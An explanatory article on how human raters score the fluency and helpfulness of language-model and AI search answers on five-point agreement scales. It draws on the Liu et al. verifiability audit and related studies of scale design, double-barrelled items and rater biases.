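# Rating the Fluency and Helpfulness of Language-Model Answers on Five-Point Agreement Scales

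## What is an agreement rating, and why is it used on language-model answers?

An agreement rating records how much a person agrees with a statement. Psychologists have measured attitudes this way since at least the 1930s. Researchers who test language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search, use the same method to measure the quality of text. A rater reads a question and the model's answer, then marks how much they agree that the answer is, say, fluent or helpful.

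Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four search engines that reply to a query with a written answer and links to web pages. One of their example queries is "What are the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope?" The first of the answer's three sentences describes what the telescope is for. The second includes the statement "Webb has captured the first direct image of an exoplanet" (a planet that orbits another star), mentions the Pillars of Creation, a region where stars form, and cites a NASA page and a CNN page. The third is about Webb's future study of an object from outside the solar system and cites another NASA page.

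For each answer in the audit, a rater saw the query, the answer without its citations, and two statements:

- "The response is fluent and cohesive."
- "The response is a helpful and informative answer to the query."

Each statement comes with five options, from Strongly Disagree to Strongly Agree, usually with Disagree, Neutral and Agree in between. The rater picks one, and researchers convert the choice to a number from 1 to 5.

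Someone who knows little about the telescope could well choose Agree or Strongly Agree for both ratings, because the sentences are readable and on the subject. But the NASA page cited for the exoplanet sentence is about Webb confirming that a planet exists, not about taking its picture. Liu and colleagues judged that this citation gave no support, the CNN citation gave partial support, and only the last one gave full support. The two ratings would probably not reflect any of this, because raters gave them before opening the cited pages.

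### One item, or a scale of many

*The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) uses the word "item" for a statement together with its row of options, so an agreement item is one statement about an answer, with options that run from disagreement to agreement. Many rating questions are not agreement items. When a hotel asks guests to score their stay from 1 to 10, or to say whether it was better or worse than their last one, it gives them no statement to agree with.

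Liu and colleagues describe each of their two items as a "five-point Likert scale", as most researchers in the field would. The name comes from the American psychologist Rensis Likert. In *A technique for the measurement of attitudes* (1932), he measured an attitude by adding up the answers to many items, rather than treating each item as its own scale. Arnold, McCroskey and Prichard, in *The Likert-Type Scale*, give the procedure's other name, the method of summated ratings, which describes it better.

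Suppose a researcher wants to know what readers think of the writing in an answer. The researcher drafts four statements: the sentences follow on from one another, the wording sounds natural, the grammar is correct, and the answer is easy to read. A rater marks Agree, Agree, Strongly Agree and Neutral, which score 4, 4, 5 and 3. The rater's score is either the total, 16 out of 20, or the average, 4. The "scale" in Likert's sense is the whole set of four statements.

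Researchers use several statements because the rating on any one of them can be misleading. A rater may be unsure what "natural" means for a list of tax rules, or may be unusually strict about commas. Over several statements, such quirks partly cancel out. Using more than one statement also lets the researcher check whether people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. Amidei and colleagues recommend this check for any real Likert scale.

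Liu and colleagues used one item for fluency and one for helpfulness and did not add them up, so strictly speaking they had two agreement items, not a Likert scale. It is normal not to combine items. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences on natural language generation (the branch of computing that deals with producing text). They classed 37 as using Likert scales, but the researchers combined the items as Likert intended in only one of those. In 64 papers, the researchers either did not name their type of scale or named it imprecisely.

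The loose use stretches to questions that have nothing to do with agreement. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, had crowdworkers score short machine-written sentences about hotels and restaurants on what they called a six-point Likert scale. The workers saw a small record of facts (this is a restaurant, the price range is moderate) and beside it two sentences that different systems had written from the record. They scored each sentence on three questions:

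- Informativeness: "Does the utterance provide all the useful information from the meaning representation?" (The meaning representation is the record of facts.)
- Naturalness: "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?"
- Quality: a question about how good the sentence was as a whole, with grammar and fluency as the things to look for.

The naturalness question is worded as a yes-or-no question, so it contains no statement to agree or disagree with. Yet it has six possible answers, and because that is an even number, there is no neutral midpoint.

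*Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) lists six papers from 2018 with a "2-point" Likert scale, which is a choice between two options. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked part of the paper's own survey on a "Likert scale" that ran from 1 for wrong to 5 for perfect.

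A reader who sees "five-point Likert scale" in a paper learns little more than that the raters had five options in some order. Only the instructions show what the raters read, and these are often missing. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in full and found guidelines for the raters in only about half.

### Fluency, perceived utility and attribution

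An invented example helps distinguish the main terms. The query is "When does Marsh Lane library close on Saturday?" and the answer is "On Saturday the library closes at 5 pm, an hour earlier than on weekdays. After that you can return books through the slot by the main door." The answer cites one page of the library's website, a history of the building that doesn't mention opening hours or a slot.

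Fluency is how well an answer reads as language, whether or not it is true, and this answer reads well. Perceived utility is how helpful and informative an answer seems to a rater who has not checked it. This answer also does well on perceived utility because it gives the closing time and adds something the person may want to know next.

Attribution is whether the sources that an answer names support its content, and on this the answer fails completely. Liu and colleagues take their test for it from earlier work by Hannah Rashkin and others. Put "According to the cited page" in front of the sentence and ask whether an ordinary listener would accept the result. "According to this history of the building, the library closes at 5 pm on Saturday" is plainly not acceptable. (From many such judgements Liu and colleagues compute citation recall, the share of an answer's statements that its citations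 fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements.)

An answer that fails this test can still be true, since the library may really close at 5. An answer that accurately copies an out-of-date timetable has perfect attribution, but it can send someone to the library when it is closed. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that they measured support, not truth. They reason that truth is difficult to establish for all but the simplest claims, whereas a good citation at least lets readers check the source and decide whether to trust it.

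Reliability and validity describe the ratings, not the answer. Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same answer agree, whether they come from the same rater or different ones. Validity is how well a rating measures what researchers say it measures. If twenty people all mark Strongly Agree that the library answer is helpful, the rating is very reliable. It is probably also a valid measure of how helpful the answer seems, but it is worthless for judging whether the citation can be trusted. Another hundred raters would not improve it, because they would all read the same fluent sentences without opening the cited page.

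### Why researchers ask people at all

Asking people to rate answers is slow and costs money, and some tasks don't require it. If a question has one right answer, such as a date, a program can compare the model's output with an answer key. This doesn't work for a paragraph on the telescope's discoveries, because many different paragraphs would be good answers.

The traditional way around this is to have a person write one good answer, the reference, and have a program count how many words the model's answer shares with it. The best-known scores of this kind are BLEU, which is standard in machine translation, and ROUGE, which is common for summaries. Such scores can favour a wrong answer over a right one. Suppose the reference for the library query is "It shuts at five on Saturdays". The wrong answer "It shuts at six on Saturdays" shares five of its six words with the reference, while the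 right answer "On Saturday the library closes at 5 pm" shares only two of its eight, "on" and "at". Real overlap scores also count runs of words, but that would not help the right answer here.

Extra references can cover more of the good wordings, but Van der Lee and colleagues cite two machine-translation studies in which adding them did not substantially improve the match between the scores and human judgement. They also object that the scores are hard to interpret, since texts with quite different faults can get the same score.

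Novikova and colleagues tested how closely 21 automatic metrics follow human ratings. They had three people rate each of 2,460 outputs from three systems. No metric correlated even moderately with the ratings of individual sentences. On a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one, the best result for a word-overlap metric was 0.30. A count of words per sentence reached 0.33, but only for one system on one dataset.

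The metrics matched human ratings more closely when the text was bad. Word-based scores correlated with informativeness ratings at between 0.3 and 0.5 for sentences that people found uninformative, but at barely 0.2 for average and good sentences. Novikova and colleagues still thought the metrics useful for comparing whole systems and for finding cases where a system does badly, and van der Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they are cheap, quick and repeatable.

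These were single sentences from the systems of 2017, so the exact figures do not apply to a long answer from a current model. The problem has probably got worse, because most answers from current models fall in the range where the metrics did poorly, and a paragraph has far more acceptable wordings than a sentence about a restaurant. Yang and colleagues similarly note that current models readily produce valid answers that share few words with any single reference. They recommend newer scores that compare meaning instead of words. These are an improvement, but the ones that use a reference still need someone to write it.

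### How common the ratings are

For years, rating scales with a fixed set of ordered options were the standard way to ask people about generated text. Gatt and Krahmer's *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes them as the dominant method. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers and found that 85 (63%) used a rating or Likert scale, 54 of them with five points. In the 89 papers that van der Lee and colleagues reviewed from two 2018 conferences, the five-point scale was the most common format. It appeared in 14 papers, while 10 asked raters which text they preferred. Fluency was the quality raters were most often asked about, in 13 papers, followed by naturalness in 8. The five-point fluency item that Liu and colleagues used in 2023 was therefore a conventional choice.

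It no longer dominates. In the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read, all from 2024 and 2025 and all about longer texts, the formats were nearly level:

| Form of judgement | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Choice between two labels, such as yes or no | 26% |
| Pairwise comparison (which of two answers is better) | 22% |
| Likert scale, in the loose sense | 22% |
| Numeric scale | 21% |
| Sorting into categories | 13% |
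| Ranking | 3% |

Some papers appear in more than one row, so Likert and numeric scales together account for at most 43%. The older reviews covered other conferences and defined their categories differently, so the fall from 63% is only a rough indication.

Fluency is still one of the four qualities that researchers most often ask about, along with relevance, coherence and correctness. Yang and colleagues, who used language models to extract data from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025, found that researchers are asking about it less often in work on dialogue and summaries. For dialogue, they suggest that models now write well enough for the question to matter less. When nearly every system scores high on an item, the ratings do little to distinguish between systems.

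Researchers are also using human evaluation less often. Yang and colleagues found human evaluation of any kind in 51% of papers in 2020 and 43% in 2025. Over the same years, the share of papers using an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate answers in place of a person, rose from under 1% to 46%. Mei and colleagues also report a decline in human evaluation for longer texts, from about 61% of papers in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

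After allowing for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, so LLM judges are not simply replacing people. One reason is that researchers need human ratings to check the judge, but only 16% of the 2025 papers report comparing the judge's ratings with human ones.

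## How is a rating collected, step by step?

Liu and colleagues published the guidelines they gave raters and screenshots of the rating interface, so readers can trace a rating from the query to the average in the results.

### The answers

Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither put citations in its answers in March 2023. They sent the same 1,450 queries to all four systems, asked no follow-up questions, and kept each system's first complete answer to each query.

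Three of the systems answered nearly every query, but NeevaAI, whose answers appeared inside an ordinary page of search results, gave no answer to 22.7% of the queries. That left roughly 5,450 answers to rate.

The queries came from 12 sources:

- Seven are sets of 100 real Google searches from Natural Questions, a public dataset that pairs searches with answers from Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues split the searches by the kind of answer in the dataset (a paragraph, a list, a table or none) and by whether there is also a short answer, such as a name or a number.
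- Two are sets of 150 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One set consists of old posts. For the other, Liu and colleagues watched the forum and sent each new question to the search engines at once, before an engine could find the Reddit thread and copy from it.
- One is a set of 150 keyword searches from the how-to site WikiHow. A language model shortened the titles of articles ("How to Cut An Avocado" became "cut avocado"), because the full titles mostly brought back text from WikiHow itself.
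- One is a set of 150 essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford, such as "What are the functions of fashion?"
- One is a set of 150 debate questions that a language model wrote, such as "Should private companies be allowed to manage public utilities?"

Almost half of the queries are therefore Google searches, many of which can be answered with just a fact or a short passage. Most of the others require an explanation or an opinion.

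### The raters

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. To qualify, a worker had to read the guidelines and rate five sample answers. Liu and colleagues reviewed each attempt themselves, wrote back to correct misunderstandings, and admitted only the workers who did well. Thirty-four people rated answers in the main round, and they could ask the researchers about awkward cases at any point.

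A worker earned $1.00 for an answer with citations and $0.38 for one without. An answer with citations took about four minutes on average, so the pay was about $15 an hour. Most of that time probably went on checking sources, which an answer without citations doesn't have. At $15 an hour, $0.38 pays for about a minute and a half, and in that time the worker had to read the answer, rate it twice and go through its sentences.

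Only one worker rated each answer, except in a random sample of 250 answers that three workers each rated. In that sample, pairs of workers gave matching ratings more than 86% of the time on both statements, after Liu and colleagues merged the five options into three. They probably used a single rating for most answers to limit cost, since the main round cost at most about $6,000 in wages and three workers per answer would have nearly tripled that. The 34 workers rated about 175 answers each on average, so one unusually strict or generous worker could affect many scores.

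### Three screens

Liu and colleagues illustrate the screens with a four-sentence answer in favour of compulsory recycling. The first sentence is a plain yes. The second lists benefits for the climate, energy use, landfill and natural resources, and has a citation partway through. The third is about jobs and the cost of waste, with no citation. The fourth is about air pollution and greenhouse gases and ends with a citation.

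On the first screen, a worker sees the query and the answer without its citations and rates how much they agree with the fluency statement and the helpfulness statement.

The second screen shows the citations again, with a ticked box beside each sentence. The worker unticks any sentence that does not need a source. Sentences that already have a citation, like the second and fourth here, stay ticked automatically. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The sky is blue", but not for questions to the user or the system's remarks about itself. "Thanksgiving dinners usually taste bad" needs a source, so the plain yes at the start of the recycling answer presumably does too.

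On the third screen, the worker opens the cited pages and judges each citation. The main choices are full support, partial support and no support. If the page cited in the second sentence covers climate and energy but not landfill, the right choice is "partial support". Three other choices are for when the page will not open, when it both supports and contradicts the sentence, and when the sentence is too unclear to judge. For full or partial support, the worker also copies the supporting passage. If a sentence has several citations, the worker judges whether together they fully support it.

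Workers finished all three screens for one answer before starting the next. They rated each answer before seeing its citations, but a worker rating a fiftieth answer had already checked the sources of dozens of others. The guidelines also include a warning that answers "may appear very fluent and well-formed" but still have small errors. This practice and warning, which ordinary search engine users don't have, could have made the workers stricter than those users, but the audit had no comparison group to test this.

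### No definition of "fluent" or "helpful"

The guidelines are five pages long and almost entirely about citations. Liu and colleagues give eight examples of sentences that need a source and four of sentences that don't. One of the eight is a claim about how many breaths the basketball player LeBron James took in February 2023, a number that almost certainly nobody knows. They then explain support in more than two pages, covering how to work out what a word like "it" refers to, how to apply the "according to" test, and what each option means.

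The only guidance for the first screen is an instruction to read the query and the answer carefully, followed by the two statements. Liu and colleagues do not define "fluent", "cohesive", "helpful" or "informative", or give an example of an answer that deserves a low mark. Workers must decide for themselves how to rate a well-written answer to a slightly different question, or an answer that is fluent but not cohesive. The introduction to the task may also have nudged them towards agreeing, because it describes the system's output as "a paragraph that contains information relevant to the user's query", which is part of what they have to judge when rating helpfulness.

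There is a reasonable case for leaving the words undefined. Perceived utility is supposed to be a user's impression, and search engine users do not get a definition of "helpful" either. Under a detailed rule, the ratings would measure how well answers fit the researchers' idea of helpfulness. However, without definitions, two workers can mark Agree for different reasons, and readers of the scores cannot tell why an answer lost a point.

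### The scores

The average rating was 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for perceived utility, about halfway between Agree and Strongly Agree. An average of 4.48 means that at least 48% of the fluency ratings were Strongly Agree, and more if any worker chose an option below Agree.

| System | Fluency | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 |
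| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 |

The four systems rank in the same order in both columns. YouChat ranks first, although its citations were the worst of the four. The gap between the top and bottom systems is only 0.19 for fluency and 0.28 for perceived utility.

The kind of query made about as much difference as the system. These are averages over the four systems:

| Source of the queries | Fluency | Perceived utility |
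|---|---|---|
| Google searches, answer in a list, short answer exists | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Google searches, answer in a paragraph, short answer exists | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Google searches, answer in a paragraph, no short answer | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Google searches, answer in a list, no short answer | 4.50 | 4.58 |
| Google searches, answer in a table, short answer exists | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| Google searches, no answer in the dataset | 4.46 | 4.52 |
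| Google searches, answer in a table, no short answer | 4.36 | 4.49 |
| WikiHow keywords | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Reddit, old posts | 4.49 | 4.45 |
| Debate questions | 4.52 | 4.43 |
| Reddit, new posts | 4.43 | 4.39 |
| All Souls essay questions | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Workers rated answers to Google searches the most helpful, especially when a short answer existed. They rated answers to essay questions and new Reddit posts the least helpful. The lowest average for any system on any source was 4.09, slightly above "Agree", for the helpfulness of Bing Chat's answers to new Reddit posts.

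Fluency varied less, except that it fell to 4.36 for searches whose answer is in a table but not in any single cell, such as "how many grammys does beyonce have without destiny's child". The search engine finds pages with related facts, such as Beyoncé's total number of awards or the first one the group won, but no page with the number itself. Liu and colleagues found that the model's response is then often a stilted string of statements from different pages.

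They call these answers "dramatically less fluent", which is strong wording for a score 0.12 below the overall average. If twelve in every hundred workers chose one option lower, the average would fall by that much. The same answers scored 4.49 for perceived utility, almost exactly the overall average. This is odd, because if the systems often failed to find what the user had asked for, one would expect helpfulness to suffer at least as much as fluency.

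### The same question in other studies

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE, a set of automatic tests for answers with citations, in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. To check the tests against human judgement, they hired raters through the company Surge AI at an average of $20 an hour. The raters judged answers from three systems: ChatGPT, a version of ChatGPT that wrote four answers and kept the one with the best citations, and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model.

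Gao and colleagues used Liu's helpfulness statement word for word, with the same five options. They measured fluency with a program that compares machine-written text with human text, instead of asking people to rate it. They treated the result mainly as a sanity check because most language models write fluently.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, also collected ratings of fluency and utility but rewrote the questions. They compared seven kinds of answer, from lists of passages copied from web pages to text that a model wrote freely. As in the audit, the raters were Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test. The raters saw the answers without citations and chose from three options instead of five, each with its own criteria. To get the top mark for fluency, an answer must have no misprints and its sentences must all "flow nicely together".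 To get the top mark for utility, it must be concise and seem to satisfy the query. An answer with too many irrelevant details gets the lowest mark for utility.

These criteria make it much clearer what a mark means. They also settle some questions in advance, since a long list of copied passages can hardly be concise. The lists did rank last for utility, probably in part because of the criteria.

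More recent studies also define their terms, but not in the same way. *MENLO* (2025), which studies how natural a model's writing seems to native speakers of 47 languages, describes five levels of fluency. At the lowest level, an answer is full of mistakes, jumps between ideas or uses the wrong regional word, such as "lift" for "elevator". At the highest, it is natural and free of errors, and it makes good use of bullet points, which few people would consider if they were only asked whether an answer was fluent.

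*DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how a model's memory of its user affects its reasoning, has a helpfulness question with five levels from 0 to 4. Level 4 is for a complete and direct answer that follows all the important instructions and leaves out anything irrelevant. Three people rated the answers, and the researchers discarded ratings that took less than ten seconds. Most adults read about 40 words in that time, so the rule removes only ratings from people who could not have read a long answer.

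In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four computer science students gave each answer a single mark for quality. The instructions list fluency, relevance and substance as the criteria, in descending order of importance. A single mark is quicker to give than separate ones, but it doesn't show whether an answer lost points for its grammar or its content. Putting fluency first is surprising, since most current models write well.

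*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead isolates fluency. The instructions, evidently written for an LLM judge, call for a score from 0 to 5 for how smoothly the answer reads. The judge sees the answer without the question, so it can't mark the answer down for missing the point. In the audit, workers saw the query when they rated fluency.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tried a version without degrees of agreement, in which five people read eight machine-written texts and answered yes, no or "I don't know" on whether each text met a criterion. Fluency was one of ten criteria, each with a definition. The raters had passed an English test, worked in an office with the researchers present, and could see the source passage the models had used.

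The table compares the versions in which people did the rating and the researchers describe what those people saw.

| Study | Wording | Options | What raters saw | Ratings per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | "The response is fluent and cohesive"; "The response is a helpful and informative answer to the query" | 5, from Strongly Disagree to Strongly Agree | Query, and answer without citations | 1 (3 in a sample of 250) |
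| Gao and colleagues | The same helpfulness statement; none on fluency | The same 5 | Question and answer; not stated whether citations were visible | Not stated |
| Worledge and colleagues | "To what extent is the response fluent and coherent?"; to what extent it seems "to be a useful answer to the query" | 3, each with criteria | Query, and answer without citations | Not stated |
| Popp and colleagues | Whether the text meets a defined criterion, such as fluency | Yes, no, "I don't know" | Source passage, question and text | 5 |
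| *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* | Overall quality, considering fluency, relevance and substance | 5, from 1 to 5 | Instruction and six answers | Not stated (4 raters in all) |
| *DRIFTLENS* | "How helpful is the response in addressing the user's request?" | 5, from 0 to 4, each described | Question and answer | 3 |

Only the audit and ALCE use the same statement, so only their scores are on the same scale, and even these are hard to compare. Both studies include questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". On old posts from that forum, the audit's four search engines averaged 4.45 for perceived utility. ALCE's three systems scored between 3.5 and 3.6.

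Some of that gap is probably real. The search engines were finished commercial products, whereas Gao and colleagues gave each model a few 100-word passages and told it to write an answer from them. But the studies also used different workers, who may have understood "helpful" differently. Neither study provides a way to separate the two explanations.

Ratings on the statement also differed little between the systems in ALCE. On a second set of questions, which were factual but ambiguous, all three systems scored between 3.7 and 3.9. Yet in the automatic tests on those questions, ChatGPT's answers contained 40% of the expected facts and Vicuna's contained 32%.

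Worledge and colleagues had trouble comparing scores even within their own study. Their workers first rated five kinds of answer, and later rated two new kinds together with one of the original five. The repeated kind received different average scores the second time. Worledge and colleagues concluded that workers were adjusting their scores to the other answers in the batch. A change of workers may also have contributed, since only 14 rated both batches.

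Workers rated all seven kinds of answer again in a single sitting so that the scores would be comparable. They earned $0.50 for seven answers. At the study's rate of $16 an hour, that covers about 16 seconds to read each answer and rate it for both fluency and utility.

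## What do raters judge when they call an answer fluent or helpful?

### Two qualities in one statement

Both statements in Liu and colleagues' audit ask about two things at once. An answer can be fluent without being cohesive, and informative without being helpful. Here is an invented answer to the query "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?":

> Red wine gets its colour from pigments called anthocyanins. Many carpets contain nylon. Salt absorbs liquid. A stain is harder to remove once it dries.

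The answer is fluent because each sentence is good English, but it isn't cohesive because none of the sentences leads to the next. It is informative but not very helpful, since it contains four facts and no advice on what to do.

If a rater chooses Neutral, scored as 3, for "The response is fluent and cohesive," nobody can tell from the number whether the system needs better sentences or better links between them. Three raters could choose Neutral for different reasons. One might think the sentences are perfect but the links hopeless, another might find both only passable, and a third might judge the sentences alone and find them dull.

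Strongly Agree is easier to interpret, since it presumably means that the answer has both qualities. Most ratings in the audit were high, which limits the problem. But the differences between the systems come from the ambiguous ratings below Strongly Agree.

Joining "helpful" and "informative" in one statement may also explain why answers to searches like the one about Beyoncé's Grammys got an average score for perceived utility, although they often gave related facts instead of the number. A worker who thought mainly about "informative" could reasonably agree with the statement, because the answer contained information about Beyoncé's awards. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by using a separate statement for each quality.

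Survey researchers call such items double-barrelled questions. In *Double Barreled Questions*, Menold (2020) ran two randomized experiments comparing double questions with versions that asked about only one of the two subjects. Average answers differed between versions, and the versions related differently to the underlying attitude, so their scores were not comparable. At least one of the single-subject versions had higher validity than the double question. Menold suggests that people may pick one subject and ignore the other.

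People in these experiments answered the double questions as quickly as the single ones, or more quickly, which fits that explanation. But Bassili and Scott (1996), in *Response Latency as a Signal to Question Problems in Survey Research*, had found that double questions took longer than repaired versions. Double questions also don't always do harm, probably because some join near-synonyms and others join quite different things. Current models rarely give answers that are fluent but not cohesive, or cohesive but not fluent, so joining those two words is probably fairly safe. Joining "helpful" and "informative" is riskier, because an answer full of facts that the person didn't need is informative but not helpful.

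### What a rater can know

"Helpful" would be hard to rate even in a statement of its own. An answer helps if it lets someone do or understand what they wanted to, but the audit's workers had not asked the questions and did not need the answers, whether about a carpet stain or about Beyoncé. They also rated each answer before opening its sources, so unless they already knew the subject, they could not tell whether it was right. They could only rate whether it looked helpful.

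People who know the subject seem to look for different things. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. Each expert read a question from Reddit and two answers, chose the better answer, and wrote a paragraph explaining why. This took 15 to 30 minutes per question.

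Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. The experts based their choice on completeness in 12 explanations and the crowdworkers in 6. The crowdworkers more often chose based on conciseness or specific detail, which don't require expertise to judge.

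In their explanations, the experts pointed out errors and omissions that a layperson would miss. One marked down an answer for saying that blood thinners break up clots, which they cannot do. Another compared two answers about baldness and preferred the one that listed more causes, but noted that both left out genetics. A reader who doesn't already know that genetics can cause baldness has no reason to think either answer incomplete.

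The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions and the experts wrote about three times as much text, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. In both groups, ease of understanding decided more choices than any other factor, and it did so equally often. So experts care about how an answer reads, but they can also judge whether it is right.

### Easy reading and belief

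A rater who cannot check an answer still has to choose an option. Research suggests that the rater may rely on processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Processing fluency is part of the reader's experience, whereas the fluency that raters score is a quality of the text. Good writing makes text easier to process, but so does repetition, and a familiar accent can do the same for speech.

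Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, summarize psychological research finding that people are more likely to judge a statement true if it is easy to process. They connect this with the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours a person's judgement of particular qualities. A fluent answer makes a good impression, and the reader then assumes its facts are correct.

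If this applies to language-model answers, raters should overlook errors in well-written answers, and better writing should raise helpfulness ratings even when the content is the same. The audit's scores fit the second prediction only in part. The four systems rank in the same order for fluency and perceived utility, but this could be because better systems are better at both. Answers to debate questions had the third-highest fluency of the 12 sources but the third-lowest perceived utility, so the workers were not just giving the same score for both.

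Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for a halo more directly. Crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them by language models. Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in a text that the same model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant but should have contained no more factual errors than usual, and Hosking and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the swapped texts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers first decided a text was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

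In a second experiment, they changed the style of the answers with instructions that the raters did not see. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to be cautious and uncertain. Two more asked for very simple or very complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 of them themselves. These are the shares of answers with factual errors, leaving out those in which the model refused the request:

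| Style requested | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but a careful check found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious answers. The workers trusted the cautious answers least, even though these tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The check covered at most about 60 answers in each style, so the exact error rates are uncertain, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

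The workers missed most of the errors even though their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

This is good evidence that tone affects which errors people notice. It is weaker evidence for processing fluency, since an assertive answer is not necessarily easier to read than a cautious one. Comparing the simple and complex answers tests processing fluency more directly. Crowdworkers found about a fifth as many errors as the careful check did in the simple answers, and about a quarter as many in the complex ones. Processing fluency predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is too small to rely on.

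Answers that sounded more assertive also tended to be rated higher in overall quality. Separate groups rated quality and assertiveness from 1 to 5, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. The correlation does not show which causes which, because people may also hear a good answer as a confident one. In the first experiment, factual errors lowered the overall quality score much less than refusals did.

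Raters can give accuracy more weight in other conditions. In *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers rated 1,200 answers to 300 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" for factual accuracy, amount of information, formality and overall acceptability. For each question, they had ten web pages to check the answers against and spent about 13 to 14 minutes on the task.

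Kamoda and colleagues then calculated how much each quality contributed to overall acceptability, which was scored from 0 to 3. The worst rating for accuracy lowered acceptability by about 2 points, compared with 0.7 for the worst rating for amount of information and 0.3 for the worst rating for formality. This suggests that crowdworkers give accuracy the most weight when they can check it.

However, the same people seem to have given all four ratings, so a halo effect could have raised the figure for accuracy. Someone who disliked an answer for another reason might also have marked it as inaccurate. Hosking and colleagues avoided this in their first experiment by having one group look for errors and another rate quality.

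The audit's workers rated helpfulness without the web pages or the time to check answers against them. Their practice at checking citations may still have affected their ratings, because Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores matched errors more closely when raters had just been looking for errors.

### Presentation and content apart

One remedy is to ask about writing and substance in separate statements. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues did this in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2024), using eight statements, each with five options from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". They collected 300 questions on climate change: 100 popular Google searches, 100 from a list of climate myths, and 100 that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia articles. Seven language models answered each question in a short paragraph.

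All 32 raters had at least an undergraduate degree in a climate-related field and had passed a test. Three of them rated each answer. They could choose "I don't know", which was not an option in the audit, and they had to say what was wrong when they disagreed with a statement.

Bulian and colleagues also helped the raters by showing them, for each statement, a one-sentence criticism of the answer written by GPT-4. For statements about content, GPT-4 also quoted Wikipedia where it could. A separate pool of raters, who never saw such criticisms, judged GPT-4's own answers. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, averaged over the seven models. An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

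| Group | Statement, shortened | GPT-4, no criticisms shown | GPT-4, criticisms shown | Range of the seven models, criticisms shown | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Presented well for a general audience | 4.45 | 4.35 | 3.22–4.54 | 0.60 |
| Presentation | Clear and easy to understand | 4.57 | 4.34 | 3.63–4.56 | 0.68 |
| Presentation | No language mistakes | 4.74 | 4.38 | 3.82–4.58 | 0.75 |
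| Presentation | Neutral and unbiased tone | 4.35 | 3.26 | 3.06–3.41 | 0.37 |
| Content | Accurate | 4.49 | 3.67 | 2.81–3.81 | 0.54 |
| Content | Addresses only what the question asks | 4.41 | 3.13 | 2.49–3.15 | 0.42 |
| Content | Addresses everything the question asks | 4.32 | 2.61 | 2.26–2.73 | 0.48 |
| Content | Conveys the uncertainty involved | 3.38 | 2.21 | 2.05–2.55 | 0.54 |

With the criticisms, GPT-4 averaged 4.1 on the presentation statements and 2.9 on the content statements. The other models showed the same pattern, except that tone scored low for all of them. Raters also agreed more about presentation than about content, with an average alpha of 0.60 against 0.50, although tone had the lowest agreement of any statement.

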